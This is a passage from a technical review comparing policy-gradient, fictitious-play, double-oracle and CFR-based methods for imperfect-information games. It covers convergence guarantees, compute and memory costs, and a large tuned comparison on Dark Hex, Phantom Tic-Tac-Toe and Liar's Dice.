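|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| PPO | 1.00 | 0.90 |
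| NFSP | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| MMD | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The comparison favoured MMD because Sokota and colleagues tuned its α and η but left PPO and NFSP at default settings. NFSP had one advantage, since its implementation was given the legal moves, while MMD and PPO had to learn them from small penalties. MMD's α and η stayed equal throughout training, falling to 0.05 at the end. This match between step size and regularisation, which the default PPO lacked, may explain much of the gap.

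Rudolph and colleagues argue that PPO failed in earlier studies for reasons like this. Researchers expected it to fail and had little incentive to tune it, and many judged it by direct matches, whose circular results make tuning harder. MMD also worked with more entropy regularisation than is normal in single-player problems. For example, a PPO program that Sokota and colleagues used for Atari games has an entropy coefficient of 0.01, the value that allowed only tiny steps in rock-paper-scissors. The controlled comparison covers how much entropy works best.

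### What the theory guarantees

Sokota and colleagues proved that MMD with a fixed magnet converges to the regularised equilibrium if the step size η is at most α/L², where α is the regularisation strength and L is the largest entry in the payoff matrix. Each iteration divides the bound on the distance to that equilibrium by 1 + αη. In rock-paper-scissors, L is 1, so α = 0.2 allows a step size of 0.2, and reducing the bound a thousandfold takes about 180 iterations. With α = 0.02, the largest allowed step size is 0.02 and the same reduction takes about 17,300 iterations. Weaker regularisation gives a better final policy, but the guaranteed convergence is much slower.

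The proof assumes exact payoffs and simultaneous updates. For sequential games, it covers a version that updates the sequence form, the list of numbers that the exp-a-spiel library uses to compute best responses. Practical implementations apply the update separately at each information state, using ordinary expected payoffs. Sokota and colleagues found that this version also converged on their four small games with η set to α/10, but they did not prove convergence.

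The practical version suits neural networks because it avoids counterfactual values. Learning those values from sampled games requires the noisy importance weights that cause trouble in neural CFR. The practical version uses ordinary expected payoffs, which don't need the weights, but CFR's convergence proof doesn't cover it.

Sokota and colleagues also did not prove convergence with annealing or a moving magnet. Two 2026 papers give different accounts of what is now known. Kubicek and colleagues write that regularised methods reach an equilibrium if α falls or the magnet follows the policy, provided the update works on the sequence form or on complete plans for the game. Holeček and Lisý know of no such result for MMD, although R-NaD has one. Both statements can be true if Kubicek and colleagues are referring to methods that, like R-NaD, solve each regularised game before changing it.

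Kubicek and colleagues also prove that if a fixed magnet has exploitability ε, the regularised equilibrium has an exploitability of at most ε + L × √(4ε/α). The bound shrinks to zero as ε does, but it is loose. With L = 1, α = 0.2 and ε = 0.01, it is 0.46.

Results for policies stored as action probabilities came later. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (2024) guarantees that some policy in the sequence comes close to the regularised equilibrium. Kalogiannis and Farina (2025), in *Policy Gradient Methods Converge Globally in Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games*, proved this for the last policy. They also proved that the number of iterations and sampled games needed grows only polynomially with the size of the game and 1/ε, where ε is the target error.

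The main difficulty is that a player's expected payoff is a complicated function of the action probabilities, so gradient steps might get stuck at a poor policy. The payoff is linear in the sequence form, however, and Kalogiannis and Farina show that the action probabilities and the sequence form can be smoothly converted into each other if the player reaches every information state often enough. With a suitable penalty, a small gradient then guarantees that the policy is close to the best one against the current opponent. The players take turns to update, and one learns much faster than the other, so the slower player in effect trains against a near-best response.

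The theorem covers three simple policy-gradient methods, under conditions that PPO programs do not meet:

- Each player sometimes picks one of its information states at random and plays the actions that lead there. If a player has 10 million information states and does this in one game in ten, it aims for any particular state once in 100 million games.
- Every action keeps a minimum probability.
- The penalty at an information state depends on how likely both players are to reach it.
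- The policies are tables rather than neural networks.

PPO with a shared network therefore still has no convergence guarantee, but a lack of good local behaviour is no longer a reason to expect policy gradients to fail in these games.

### Less noisy advantage estimates

Fan and Farina identify a source of noise in PPO that does not fade during training. PPO usually estimates advantages by generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which sums the temporal-difference errors from an action onward, giving later errors less weight. Each error is the change in estimated value from one move to the next, plus any reward. In a single-player problem, a trained policy becomes nearly deterministic and few of these errors remain. At an equilibrium with hidden information, players keep randomising, so the errors persist.

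Matching pennies is again the simplest case. Player 1 secretly chooses heads, and player 2 then chooses at random, so player 1's choice has an advantage of zero. But the value of the position jumps from 0 to +1 or −1 when player 2 moves, and if GAE weights all later changes in value equally, it includes this jump in the advantage estimate for player 1's choice. The estimate is correct on average but has a variance of 1, even with a perfect value network.

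Their remedy, Q-boosting, measures each later prediction error against the value of the action taken instead of the value of the position. Once player 2's choice of heads is taken into account, the result is fully predicted, so the estimate is exactly zero. The idea is close to DREAM's baseline, and it needs a network that estimates the value of every action and takes both players' hidden information as input during training.

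PPO with this change, which Fan and Farina call VRPO, reached an exploitability more than 15% lower than MMD, two forms of PPO, and PPG, a PPO variant that trains its value estimates in a separate phase. They tested the methods on the abrupt versions of Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 3x3 Dark Hex, and on Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice, using five runs of about 4 million games each. VRPO took about 5% more computation. All methods used the same learning rates and took their other settings from a standard library, so tuning each method individually might narrow the gap, although the baselines did better than in Rudolph and colleagues' study.

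The method also beat PerfectDou, the previous best program for the three-player card game Dou Dizhu, by 0.152 ± 0.004 points per deal after similar training. This result shows that the estimator works at scale, but it does not measure exploitability. VRPO has to sum values over all legal actions, so Fan and Farina split complicated moves into several smaller decisions. This cut the maximum number of actions in Dou Dizhu from 27,472 to 35.

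### A magnet that follows the network

A uniform magnet pulls the policy towards bad actions as strongly as good ones. The regularised equilibrium then gives each action a probability proportional to exp(q(a)/α). With α = 0.2, an action with a value 1 lower than the best one is 0.7% as likely to be played, but 100 such actions competing with the best one together take 40% of the probability. If the magnet gave those 100 actions only 1% in total, they would take less than 0.01%.

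EMAgnet, by Maidment and colleagues, replaces the uniform magnet in PPO with a slowly moving copy of the policy network. After each update, it shifts the copy's weights a small fraction of the way towards the current weights. As the policy stops playing bad actions, the copy gradually does too, so the penalty can stay strong throughout training. Averaging weights does not average policies, so the method is only loosely related to the tabular moving magnet, and the evidence for it is experimental.

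Maidment and colleagues compared EMAgnet with PPO under a uniform magnet, using two schedules for annealing the entropy bonus. They tried 700 combinations of settings for each method on every game and ran the best one with 24 random seeds. The table gives the better of the two schedules for the uniform magnet. The "forfeit" versions add an action that always leads to a larger loss than an ordinary one, and the "control" versions are the marker-steering games described earlier.

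| Game | Uniform magnet | EMAgnet, final network | EMAgnet, averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.240 | 0.314 | 0.249 |
| Goofspiel, 4 cards | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.022 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors, forfeit | 0.338 | 0.275 | 0.201 |
| Goofspiel, forfeit | 0.030 | 0.021 | 0.017 |
| Kuhn poker, forfeit | 0.022 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors, control | 0.367 | 0.281 | 0.179 |
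| Goofspiel, control | 0.429 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| Kuhn poker, control | 0.044 | 0.032 | 0.032 |

EMAgnet was significantly better on every game except plain biased rock-paper-scissors, and adding a single useless action to that game put it ahead. The averaged weights usually gave a better policy than the final network. The underlying games are tiny, however, and the results do not show how the method generalises.

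The one outside test, on FootsiesGym, was less favourable to EMAgnet. McDonald and colleagues also tested prioritised fictitious self-play, which trains the current policy against past policies, picking those that beat it most often. This method beat all the regularised methods in direct matches, and trained opponents won significantly less often against it than against EMAgnet. Despite the light tuning, the result suggests that training against a population of past opponents may still help in games unlike card and board games.

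### Starting games in the middle

Random exploration is poor at finding actions that require many correct steps. In FootsiesGym, PPO with a constant entropy bonus briefly learned the hardest special attack, then lost it. McDonald and colleagues suggest that the regularisation that prevents cycling may also eliminate valuable moves that are hard to carry out.

In *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*, Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026) start some training games from positions recorded in skilled play. The recorded players must be good at the mechanics of the game but need not choose well between plans. Self-play can then train on the important decisions without first learning the long sequence of moves that leads to them. With the same computing budget, PPO with either a uniform or an EMAgnet magnet could reach low exploitability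 in control games with much harder exploration. The tests used synthetic positions, so the benefit of real human data is still untested.

With hidden information, this shortcut can change the equilibrium. In the bluffing game from the first section, one bet in four is a bluff at equilibrium. Suppose the recorded positions come from players who always bet, so half the bets are bluffs. If player 2 trained only from these positions, it would learn to call every time, which costs a sixth of a dollar per game against a best response.

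Lanier and colleagues greatly reduce this bias by adding a marker to each player's observations that shows whether the game began normally or from a recorded position. The network can then learn a separate policy for each case while sharing skills such as movement between them, and only the policy for normal starts is used as the final result. However, the method requires a simulator that can load any recorded position, including its hidden information, so it loses part of the advantage of learning from complete games alone.

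## What each method costs to run

Training requires both games and gradient steps, and a method can need few of one but many of the other. *Model-free Neural Counterfactual Regret Minimization with Bootstrap Learning* counts them separately, as positions visited during play and as stored samples used to train the networks. Each total is the number of outer iterations multiplied by the number per iteration.

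In the table below, the figures for NFSP, PSRO and PPO are for runs of 10 million steps, where a step is one move by one player, with the default settings from which Rudolph and colleagues began their tuning. The figures for Deep CFR are for 450 iterations with the settings Brown and colleagues used for flop hold'em. Because flop hold'em is a much larger game, the table shows how each method's computation is divided, not which method needs the least computation to reach a given exploitability.

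| | NFSP | PSRO, k policies per player | Deep CFR | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play | 10 million steps | 1,000 games to train each policy, plus 1,000k² to fill the payoff table | 9 million passes through the game | 10 million steps |
| Gradient steps | 156,250 updates on batches of 128 | One Q-learning run per policy | 3.6 million on batches of 10,000, plus the average-policy network | 156,250 on batches of 256 |
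| Networks kept | Q-network, its frozen copy and average-policy network for each player | All 2k policies | Two advantage networks and one average-policy network | One for both players |
| Data kept | Up to 2.2 million records per player | Replay buffer of the current oracle, and k² payoffs | Up to 120 million records | 1,024 steps at a time |
| Rewindable simulator | No | No | Yes | No |
| One decision with the finished policy | One network run | One network run, after drawing a policy for the game | One network run | One network run |

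### How many iterations each algorithm needs

Tabular versions of the algorithms show how many iterations each one needs, because a table has no training error. An iteration of fictitious play also costs about as much as an iteration of CFR, since both need the payoff of every action against the opponent's policy. Rudolph and colleagues ran several tabular solvers for 512 iterations and measured exploitability:

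| Game | Fictitious play | CFR | CFR+ | Discounted CFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt 3x3 Dark Hex | 0.193 | 0.030 | 0.0012 | 0.0010 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.0016 | 0.0004 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.287 | 0.016 | 0.0005 | 0.0004 |

On ordinary 3x3 Dark Hex, where the first player can win without mixing, every solver got below one millionth.

Fictitious play is 60 to 580 times more exploitable than CFR+ after the same number of iterations. If its exploitability kept falling in proportion to 1/√t, it would need about 14 million iterations to match CFR+ on abrupt Dark Hex. No one could solve a complete reinforcement-learning problem that many times, so NFSP has to use partially trained best responses.

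The gap between NFSP and Deep CFR should be smaller than the one between fictitious play and CFR+, because Deep CFR approximates linear CFR rather than CFR+. Plain CFR beats fictitious play by a factor of only 6 to 18 on these games. Linear CFR was not in the test, but it is a special case of discounted CFR, so its result would probably fall between those of plain and discounted CFR. The test also had no double-oracle solver, so there is no iteration count to compare with PSRO's.

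### NFSP and policy gradients

With the default settings, PPO plays 8 copies of the game for 128 steps each, which makes a batch of 1,024 steps. It splits the batch into four minibatches, trains on all of them four times, and then discards the batch. That is 16 gradient steps per batch, so a run of 10 million steps of play takes 156,250 gradient steps and processes 40 million training samples.

PPG keeps data a little longer. It stores 32 batches, or 32,768 steps, and goes through them six times in its separate value-training phase.

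NFSP updates its networks every 64 steps, which also makes 156,250 updates in a run. If each update uses a batch of 128 for the Q-network and another 128 for the average-policy network, the total is again 40 million samples. With these defaults, NFSP trains on about as many samples as PPO, but uses half of them to imitate the player's own past behaviour.

NFSP's average-policy network also has less data to learn from. Only one game in ten adds to the reservoir buffer, so a run of 10 million steps produces about 500,000 records per player. The default reservoir holds 2 million, so it never fills in a run of this length. The network trains on each record about 20 times on average, while the Q-network trains on each step about twice.

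### PSRO's payoff table

PSRO requires games both to train its oracles and to fill its payoff table. The number of training games is proportional to k, the number of policies per player, while the number needed to fill the table is proportional to k².

The defaults of Rudolph and colleagues allow 1,000 games for each oracle and 1,000 for each payoff, so the table costs more than the training as soon as each player has three policies. Bighashdel and colleagues gave each oracle 10,000 games in their poker experiments, which delays the point at which the table takes over:

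| Policies per player | Training, 1,000 games per oracle | Training, 10,000 games per oracle | Payoff table, 1,000 games per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20,000 | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| 30 | 60,000 | 600,000 | 900,000 |
| 100 | 200,000 | 2 million | 10 million |

Comparisons at a fixed number of games depend on which games are counted. If each oracle trains on 1,000 games, a million games is enough for 500 policies per player when only training games count, but for only about 30 when the games used to fill in the payoff table count too.

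Playing fewer games per entry makes the table noisier. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the average of 1,000 games has a standard error of up to about 0.03. Reducing this error to 0.01 takes 10,000 games per entry, or 100 million games for a table with 100 policies per player.

Evaluation games need no gradient steps, so each takes much less compute than a training game. The compute used to train the oracles is usually harder to reduce. Bighashdel and colleagues point out that parallel versions such as DCH and Pipeline PSRO save time but do not reduce the number of best responses to train, and they need substantial computing resources. Other methods replace some simulation with a learned model of the game, or skip some entries in the payoff table, but still train the same number of oracles. Sharing data between the players, as Bighashdel and colleagues do, halves the training games from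 2 million to 1 million over 100 iterations but does not change the payoff table.

### Deep CFR's retraining

In flop hold'em, Brown and colleagues trained a new advantage network for each player on every iteration, using 4,000 minibatches of 10,000 records. Over 450 iterations with two players, that comes to 36 billion training samples, not counting those for the average-policy network. This is about 900 times the 40 million samples PPO used in the runs above. However, Deep CFR's network was less than a fifth the size of the networks Rudolph and colleagues used, so each sample took several times less computation.

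Most of this work is repetition, because each iteration trains a new network that differs only slightly from the last one. Training one network takes 4,000 minibatches, or 40 million records, which equals the capacity of the advantage memory. In limit hold'em, each network takes 32,000 minibatches of 20,000 records, or 16 times the memory's capacity.

Brown and colleagues tested two ways to reduce Deep CFR's training time, continuing from the old network instead of retraining from scratch and training for fewer steps, but both gave worse policies. They report that Deep CFR and NFSP both spent most of their running time on gradient steps, which is why Deep CFR's lead over NFSP was smaller in time than in samples.

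Bootstrapping from the previous network greatly reduces the repeated training in each iteration. In *Model-free Neural Counterfactual Regret Minimization with Bootstrap Learning*, one configuration for flop hold'em trains its value networks for only 32 minibatches of 128 records per iteration, from a memory of 1 million records per player. In limit hold'em it uses 64 minibatches and 4 million records. Total training over a run also depends on how many iterations the method needs. The method still keeps a policy memory of at least 10 million records to learn the average policy.

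ESCHER also does a lot of training on little data. With its default settings, it plays 1,000 games to train the value network and another 1,000 per player to collect regrets. It then trains each network for 5,000 minibatches of 2,048. If it trains one value network and one regret network per player, it uses about 10,000 training samples per game, compared with about 40 for PPO in a game of ten moves.

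### Memory and the finished policy

Deep CFR's memories are its largest use of storage. Steinberger needed 25 gigabytes for one player's policy memory. If that memory held 40 million records, as in the experiments of Brown and colleagues, each record took about 625 bytes. At that record size, Deep CFR's two advantage memories and one policy memory, with 40 million records each, would fill 75 gigabytes.

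NFSP can need nearly as much memory as Deep CFR in a large game. In limit hold'em, Heinrich and Silver stored up to 30.6 million records per player, or about 61 million in all. Their networks were also much larger than Deep CFR's, with over 1.5 million weights between the hidden layers alone. Rudolph and colleagues capped NFSP's reservoir at 4 million records because of memory limits.

PSRO and Single Deep CFR store networks instead of records, which usually takes less space. With 100 policies per player, PSRO would store 200 networks, which would take roughly half a gigabyte if they were the size that Rudolph and colleagues used.

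Playing a game with any of these finished policies takes one network run per decision. Computing the exact action probabilities of a mixture, for example to measure its exploitability, requires running every stored network and applying the reach weights.

Steinberger notes that computing those weights from scratch takes up to one run of each network per decision the player has made. With 450 saved networks, a player's sixth decision needs up to 2,700 runs, or 450 if the program has followed the game from the start and stored the weights.

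Computing exact exploitability requires a policy's action probabilities at every information state. Abrupt 3x3 Dark Hex has 27.3 million of these states, so checking a single network takes one run per state. Checking a PSRO mixture with 100 policies per player takes 2.7 billion network runs, and checking a Single Deep CFR policy with 450 networks per player takes 12.3 billion. The best-response calculation takes under a minute on this game, so the network runs take most of the time.

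### Measured time and memory

Rudolph and colleagues used about 345,000 CPU hours for 7,000 training runs of 10 million steps each, an average of 49 CPU hours per run. A CPU hour is one processor core working for an hour. To tune one method on one game, they tried 50 combinations of settings with three random seeds each, which is 150 runs, or about 7,400 CPU hours.

Their appendix plots the training time and memory use of the tuning runs for each game and method, on axes that reach 60 hours and 140 gigabytes. They caution that these figures depend on hardware and on how well each program is optimised, and give them for reference only. The programs also came from different sources. R-NaD used JAX, ESCHER used TensorFlow, and the others used PyTorch, so a difference in running time may come from the software and not the algorithm.

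Tabular CFR+ would be competitive on these games, and deep learning is worth using only when the table no longer fits in memory. One payoff calculation takes 30 to 90 seconds on the 3x3 games, so 512 iterations of CFR+ take roughly 4 to 13 hours. With all cores busy on a 24-core machine, that is 100 to 300 core-hours, as much compute as two to six average neural runs, and it would reach an exploitability of 0.002 or less.

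*OpenHoldem* (2020), a benchmark for no-limit hold'em programs, gives training times for variants of a single PPO-based program, which makes for a cleaner comparison:

| Variant | Training time | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Full program | 8.4 hours | 1,597 |
| Plain self-play | 8.4 hours | 1,033 |
| Delta-uniform self-play, which draws opponents from past versions | 8.6 hours | 931 |
| Population-based training | 8.9 hours | 892 |
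| Full program without the betting history | 6.3 hours | 896 |
| Simple vector input | 3.8 hours | 78 |

Elo is based on match results, so it does not measure exploitability. The choice of training opponents changed the time by at most 6%, while the choice of network input more than halved it. Keeping past opponents therefore takes little extra compute when the current policy trains against them continuously. PSRO takes more compute because it trains a new policy for every addition to the population.

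### Graphics processors and fast simulators

Graphics processors are fast when they apply the same operation to many pieces of data at once, as in gradient steps on large batches or thousands of copies of a simple game. Reddi and colleagues measured 20 million steps a second on the slowest game in BluffJAX. At that speed, the 10 million steps of a typical training run would take half a second. The average run by Rudolph and colleagues completed about 57 steps per core-second, including all the network training.

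The BluffJAX speeds are for random play, with no network choosing the moves. The speed of the three CPU libraries in the comparison levelled off as the number of game copies grew, and BluffJAX was at least ten times faster than them at 1,000 copies or more.

Complicated rules reduce the advantage of running many copies of a game on a graphics processor, because JAX computes every branch of the rules for every copy and then discards the results it does not need. A step has 11 branches in five-card draw and one in Kuhn poker. The program also computes a new deal at every step in case the game has just ended. Memory is another limit, and in Kemps, which uses the most memory of any game in the suite, speed suffered beyond 1,000 copies. Using several graphics processors raised the speed by an average factor of only 2.3.

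The tree traversal in Deep CFR is harder to run this way. External sampling branches, and the size and shape of each pass depend on the cards and the opponent's actions, so copies that finish early have to wait for the others. Outcome sampling, NFSP and policy gradients only play games forwards, so a program can restart any copy that finishes.

Reddi and colleagues tested Deep CFR with only 100 passes per iteration and 200 training steps per network, compared with 10,000 and 4,000 in flop hold'em. It came close to equilibrium on Kuhn poker but did poorly on Leduc, which may be due as much to the limited computation as to the method.

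When simulating games takes very little computation, most of the computation goes into training the networks. As a rule of thumb, training on a sample takes about three times as much computation as running the network once. PPO runs the network once to choose a move and then trains on that move four times, so training takes about 12/13 of its network computation. A faster simulator doesn't reduce the training computation, but larger batches can make it more efficient.

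The PPO settings of Reddi and colleagues illustrate the change. With 1,024 copies playing 64 steps each, a batch has 65,536 steps and a minibatch has 16,384. A run of 10 million steps still uses about 40 million training samples, but it takes roughly 2,400 gradient steps instead of 156,250. Each gradient step uses the hardware better, but the policy is updated far less often, so the learning rate and other settings need retuning.

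Fast simulators therefore favour methods that discard their data. Deep CFR's ability to learn from few visited positions matters less when positions can be generated quickly, and it still has to process 36 billion training samples. NFSP still needs its reservoir, which now has to share the graphics processor's memory with the game copies. Reddi and colleagues used a reservoir of only 100,000 records, a twentieth of the usual default for Leduc. PSRO speeds up most when filling its payoff table, since evaluation games are independent and need no training, but it still has to train its oracles largely in sequence.

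Reusing each game many times becomes worth the extra gradient steps when play is slow and cannot be sped up, as with a physical robot or a computationally demanding video game. A robot cannot return to an earlier state to try another action, as Deep CFR's external sampling requires, so the methods that could benefit are NFSP and the forms of neural CFR that learn from complete games.

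## The controlled comparison on five mid-sized games

Rudolph and colleagues assembled the five mid-sized games to test what they call the policy gradient hypothesis. It holds that well-tuned PPO, MMD and similar methods do at least as well as model-free methods based on fictitious play, double oracle or CFR in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information. They posted their results in February 2025 and published them at ICLR in 2026. Their comparison was the largest of its kind, with 7,000 training runs and exact exploitability computed for each.

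NFSP represented fictitious play, PSRO represented double oracle, and ESCHER represented CFR. The study compared these with three generic policy-gradient methods (PPO, PPG and MMD). R-NaD was the seventh algorithm. The researchers used code from existing libraries where they could, to reduce the risk of programming errors. Every algorithm used the Adam optimizer and the same network, with three layers of 512 units.

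### Tuning first, then fresh runs

In the tuning phase, each algorithm got 50 random combinations of settings on each game, and each combination ran for 10 million steps with three random seeds. To make a combination, the program multiplied most default values by a random power of two between 1/8 and 8. This phase took 5,250 runs.

In the evaluation phase, Rudolph and colleagues reran the five best combinations for each algorithm and game with ten new seeds each, which added 1,750 runs. New seeds are needed because the best result in a large search is partly due to luck. If all 50 combinations were equally good and exploitability had a standard deviation of 0.03 between runs, three-run averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.017. The combination with the best average would then look about 0.04 better than it really was.

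To check their code, they trained MMD and then trained an opponent to exploit it, as Sokota and colleagues had done. The estimated exploitability was about 0.14 on Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 0.20 on abrupt Dark Hex, against the published 0.15 and 0.20. Their estimates are lower bounds. Tabular fictitious play, the slowest of the tabular solvers, reached 0.10 and 0.19 in 512 iterations, so a good neural run of this length still ends far from equilibrium.

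### Results on the five games

The three generic policy gradients had the lowest exploitability and were roughly equal. NFSP and R-NaD matched or approached them in a few cases but usually did worse, and ESCHER was not competitive on any game. PSRO did poorly on abrupt Dark Hex and on both versions of Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe. Its results on ordinary Dark Hex were erratic. With several combinations of settings, it found an exact equilibrium on some seeds but not others.

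Rudolph and colleagues also picked strong policies from the evaluation runs and computed their exact average payoffs against one another. Luck in the games doesn't affect these payoffs, but they depend on which policy represents each algorithm. The table gives MMD's average winnings per game, with each side playing each seat half the time. PPO's and PPG's figures differ from MMD's by at most 0.03.

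| Game | Against NFSP | Against ESCHER | Against PSRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice, two five-sided dice each | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| 3x3 Dark Hex | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Abrupt 3x3 Dark Hex | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.28 |

Liar's Dice and Dark Hex cannot end in a draw, so winnings of 0.49 mean that MMD won about 75% of its Liar's Dice games against PSRO. Against NFSP it won about 55%, which is the narrowest gap in the table. Liar's Dice is also the only one of the five games that is not played on nine cells.

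The first player can always win ordinary Dark Hex, so the matches mostly measure which programs have learned to do so. Even if MMD won every game in which it moved first, ESCHER won at most 48% of the games in which ESCHER moved first. By the same calculation, NFSP won at most 77% and PSRO at most 71%. An equilibrium policy never loses on average, so the PSRO policy in these matches did not come from one of the perfect runs.

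The ranking of the weaker methods changes from game to game. NFSP beat ESCHER by 0.27 on Liar's Dice and by 0.31 on ordinary Dark Hex, but lost to it by 0.02 on Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, where McAleer and colleagues had also found the two about equal. In direct play, R-NaD came close to the generic policy gradients or did worse than them.

### PSRO with longer training

PSRO's default of 1,000 training games per policy is very low for games this large, given that Lanctot and colleagues used up to 250,000 on a version of Leduc. PSRO's policies may have been undertrained, so Rudolph and colleagues reran the search on four of the games with 2,500 to 160,000 training games per policy instead of 125 to 8,000. The table gives the exploitability that the best 10% and the best 25% of the 50 combinations reached or beat.

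| Game | Best 10%, shorter training | Best 10%, longer training | Best 25%, shorter training | Best 25%, longer training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x3 Dark Hex | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Abrupt 3x3 Dark Hex | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Longer training made PSRO worse on all four games. At an exploitability of 1, a best-responding opponent always wins from either seat. Random play is less exploitable because a random player sometimes wins by luck, but the median combination had an exploitability of 0.99 or 1.00 on every game in both searches.

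PSRO probably did poorly because training was limited to 10 million steps. If a game lasts about ten moves, that is about a million games. Not counting the games used for the payoff table, this is enough to train 500 policies per player at the default setting, but only three at 160,000 games each. Each of these policies is nearly deterministic, and an opponent who knows a deterministic policy can predict its hidden moves. PSRO could therefore have either many badly trained policies or a few better ones that were easy to predict. In the rerun, training each policy for longer did not solve the problem within 10 million steps, but the rerun did not test PSRO with 100 times as many steps.

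### The entropy coefficient

Rudolph and colleagues tested entropy coefficients, which weight the bonus for random play, from about 0.006 to 0.4. Average exploitability was lowest between 0.05 and 0.2. PPO's default coefficient is 0 in Stable Baselines and RLlib, 0.01 in OpenSpiel and PufferLib, and 0.01 or less in three other common libraries.

A researcher who ran PPO with library defaults as a baseline was therefore using at most a fifth of the smallest value in the good range. Ordinary tuning might not have fixed this, because the same search centred on 0.01 would have stopped at 0.08, near the bottom of the range.

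To see which settings mattered, Rudolph and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict exploitability from them. For the three policy-gradient methods on five games, the entropy coefficient had the most influence in 13 of the 15 cases. It came second to the learning rate in the other two, PPG and MMD on ordinary Dark Hex, the game that needs no mixing. The strength of R-NaD's reward penalty, which serves a similar purpose, also ranked first on four of the five games. The KL penalty that distinguishes MMD from PPO usually ranked much lower, which fits the finding that the two perform alike.

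These coefficients are relative to the spread of the advantages, because the PPO program first rescales the advantages in each batch to a standard deviation of 1. If their original standard deviation was 0.5, a coefficient of 0.1 has the effect of α = 0.05 in the MMD formulas, where α is in units of payoff. A constant coefficient therefore amounts to a falling α as the advantages shrink during training.

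The finding is a good explanation for why PPO had looked weak for so long, including in the experiments of Sokota and colleagues. But this is still an inference, because Rudolph and colleagues did not rerun the older papers' baselines with a larger coefficient.

### How fair was the tuning?

Rudolph and colleagues expected the game-theoretic methods to lose, and one of them, Samuel Sokota, was the lead author of the MMD paper. They acknowledge that readers should scrutinise their role in the tuning. They tried the same number of combinations of settings for each algorithm, and published their code, every setting and the results of all the runs.

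The searches started from better settings for some algorithms than for others. The policy gradients began with an entropy coefficient of 0.05, which Sokota and colleagues had settled on while working on two of these five games. Most of NFSP's defaults came from an example program for Leduc. Poor defaults are a less likely explanation for ESCHER's results, because its main defaults came from its inventors' settings for Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 4x4 Dark Hex.

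The learning rates seem to have handicapped NFSP and PSRO. Both had a default of 0.01, so their search ran from 0.00125 to 0.08, while PPO's ran from about 0.00003 to 0.002. Every rate tried for NFSP and PSRO was above Adam's usual default of 0.001. In the analysis of which settings mattered, the learning rate of NFSP's Q-network ranked first on both abrupt games. A search over lower rates would take little compute and might narrow the gap.

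R-NaD may have had a similar problem. Its reference policy should move at the end of each phase, and the default phase length was 50,000, again from settings for Leduc. At the default of 256 samples per batch, a run of 10 million steps has only about 39,000 batches. If phase length is measured in batches, the reference would have moved in only about 43% of the random hyperparameter combinations. Tuning could still select those combinations, so this probably wasted part of the search without ruling out good results.

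Two other choices affected the families differently. NFSP and PSRO trained a separate network for each player, so each network learned from about half of the data, whereas the other five algorithms used one network for both seats. The budget of 10 million steps may also favour methods that use their latest policy. Preliminary experiments suggested that every algorithm was still improving at that point, and methods that average their past policies carry early mistakes for longer. More training may not help NFSP much, though, because fictitious play converges slowly on these games even with exact best responses.

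None of this is likely to reverse the result for the original NFSP and PSRO, whose losses were large on most of the games, but it makes the size of the gap uncertain. Rudolph and colleagues say that the losing methods may have strong settings outside the range they searched, and they do not expect the ranking to hold in every game with hidden information.

### Why Xu and colleagues found the opposite

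Xu and colleagues also compared policy gradients with NFSP and neural CFR, and the policy gradients did badly on everything larger than Kuhn poker. The two experiments have little in common:

| | Rudolph and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradients | PPO, PPG, MMD | QPG, RPG |
| Settings for the policy gradients | 50 combinations per game | One combination each, from an earlier paper |
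| Neural CFR | ESCHER | OS-DeepCFR, DREAM, two VR-Deep variants |
| Information states | 6.0 to 27.3 million | 12 to 81,027 |
| Training | 10 million steps | 10 million games |
| Hidden layers | Three of 512 units | Three of 64 units |

Part of the difference comes from the algorithms, since QPG and RPG lack PPO's limit on the size of each update. The policy gradient hypothesis covers only methods that, like MMD, raise expected payoff, reward randomness in the policy and limit the size of each update, so poor results for QPG and RPG do not count against it.

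Tuning explains more of the difference in results. Xu and colleagues list no entropy coefficient among the settings for QPG and RPG, and they used the same settings on every game, but they searched over 25 combinations for the VR-Deep variants. They also note that policy-gradient methods are sensitive to their settings, which is close to what Rudolph and colleagues found.

Neural CFR probably looked so good because the games were small. On the largest game in their exploitability tests, Xu and colleagues played more than 100 games per information state, while Rudolph and colleagues had 0.4 to 1.7 steps per state. With so much data, a network works almost like a table, and tabular CFR converges quickly. Consistent with this, Reddi and colleagues found that on Kuhn and Leduc poker, which are also small games, PPO was less exploitable when combined with NFSP's averaging than on its own.

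NFSP is the only algorithm in both experiments. It did worse than the neural CFR methods in one and the generic policy gradients in the other. The two papers' results could both be correct, but they don't show how PPO ranks against the VR-Deep variants.

### Later results and missing runs

Fan and Farina tested VRPO on three of the five games in May 2026, and even their baselines did better than those of Rudolph and colleagues. Their runs lasted roughly four times as many games, and they used a different optimizer and a transformer, a network that can process a player's whole sequence of observations. The 2025 figures are therefore not the best that policy gradients can do on these games.

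Their settings also support the entropy finding. VRPO's penalty for departing from uniform play starts at 0.1 and falls to 0.05 by the end of training, within the range Rudolph and colleagues recommend. The two studies are not fully independent, since Gabriele Farina co-wrote both. Fan and Farina ran no method based on fictitious play, double oracle or CFR, so their gains add no evidence about how the families rank.

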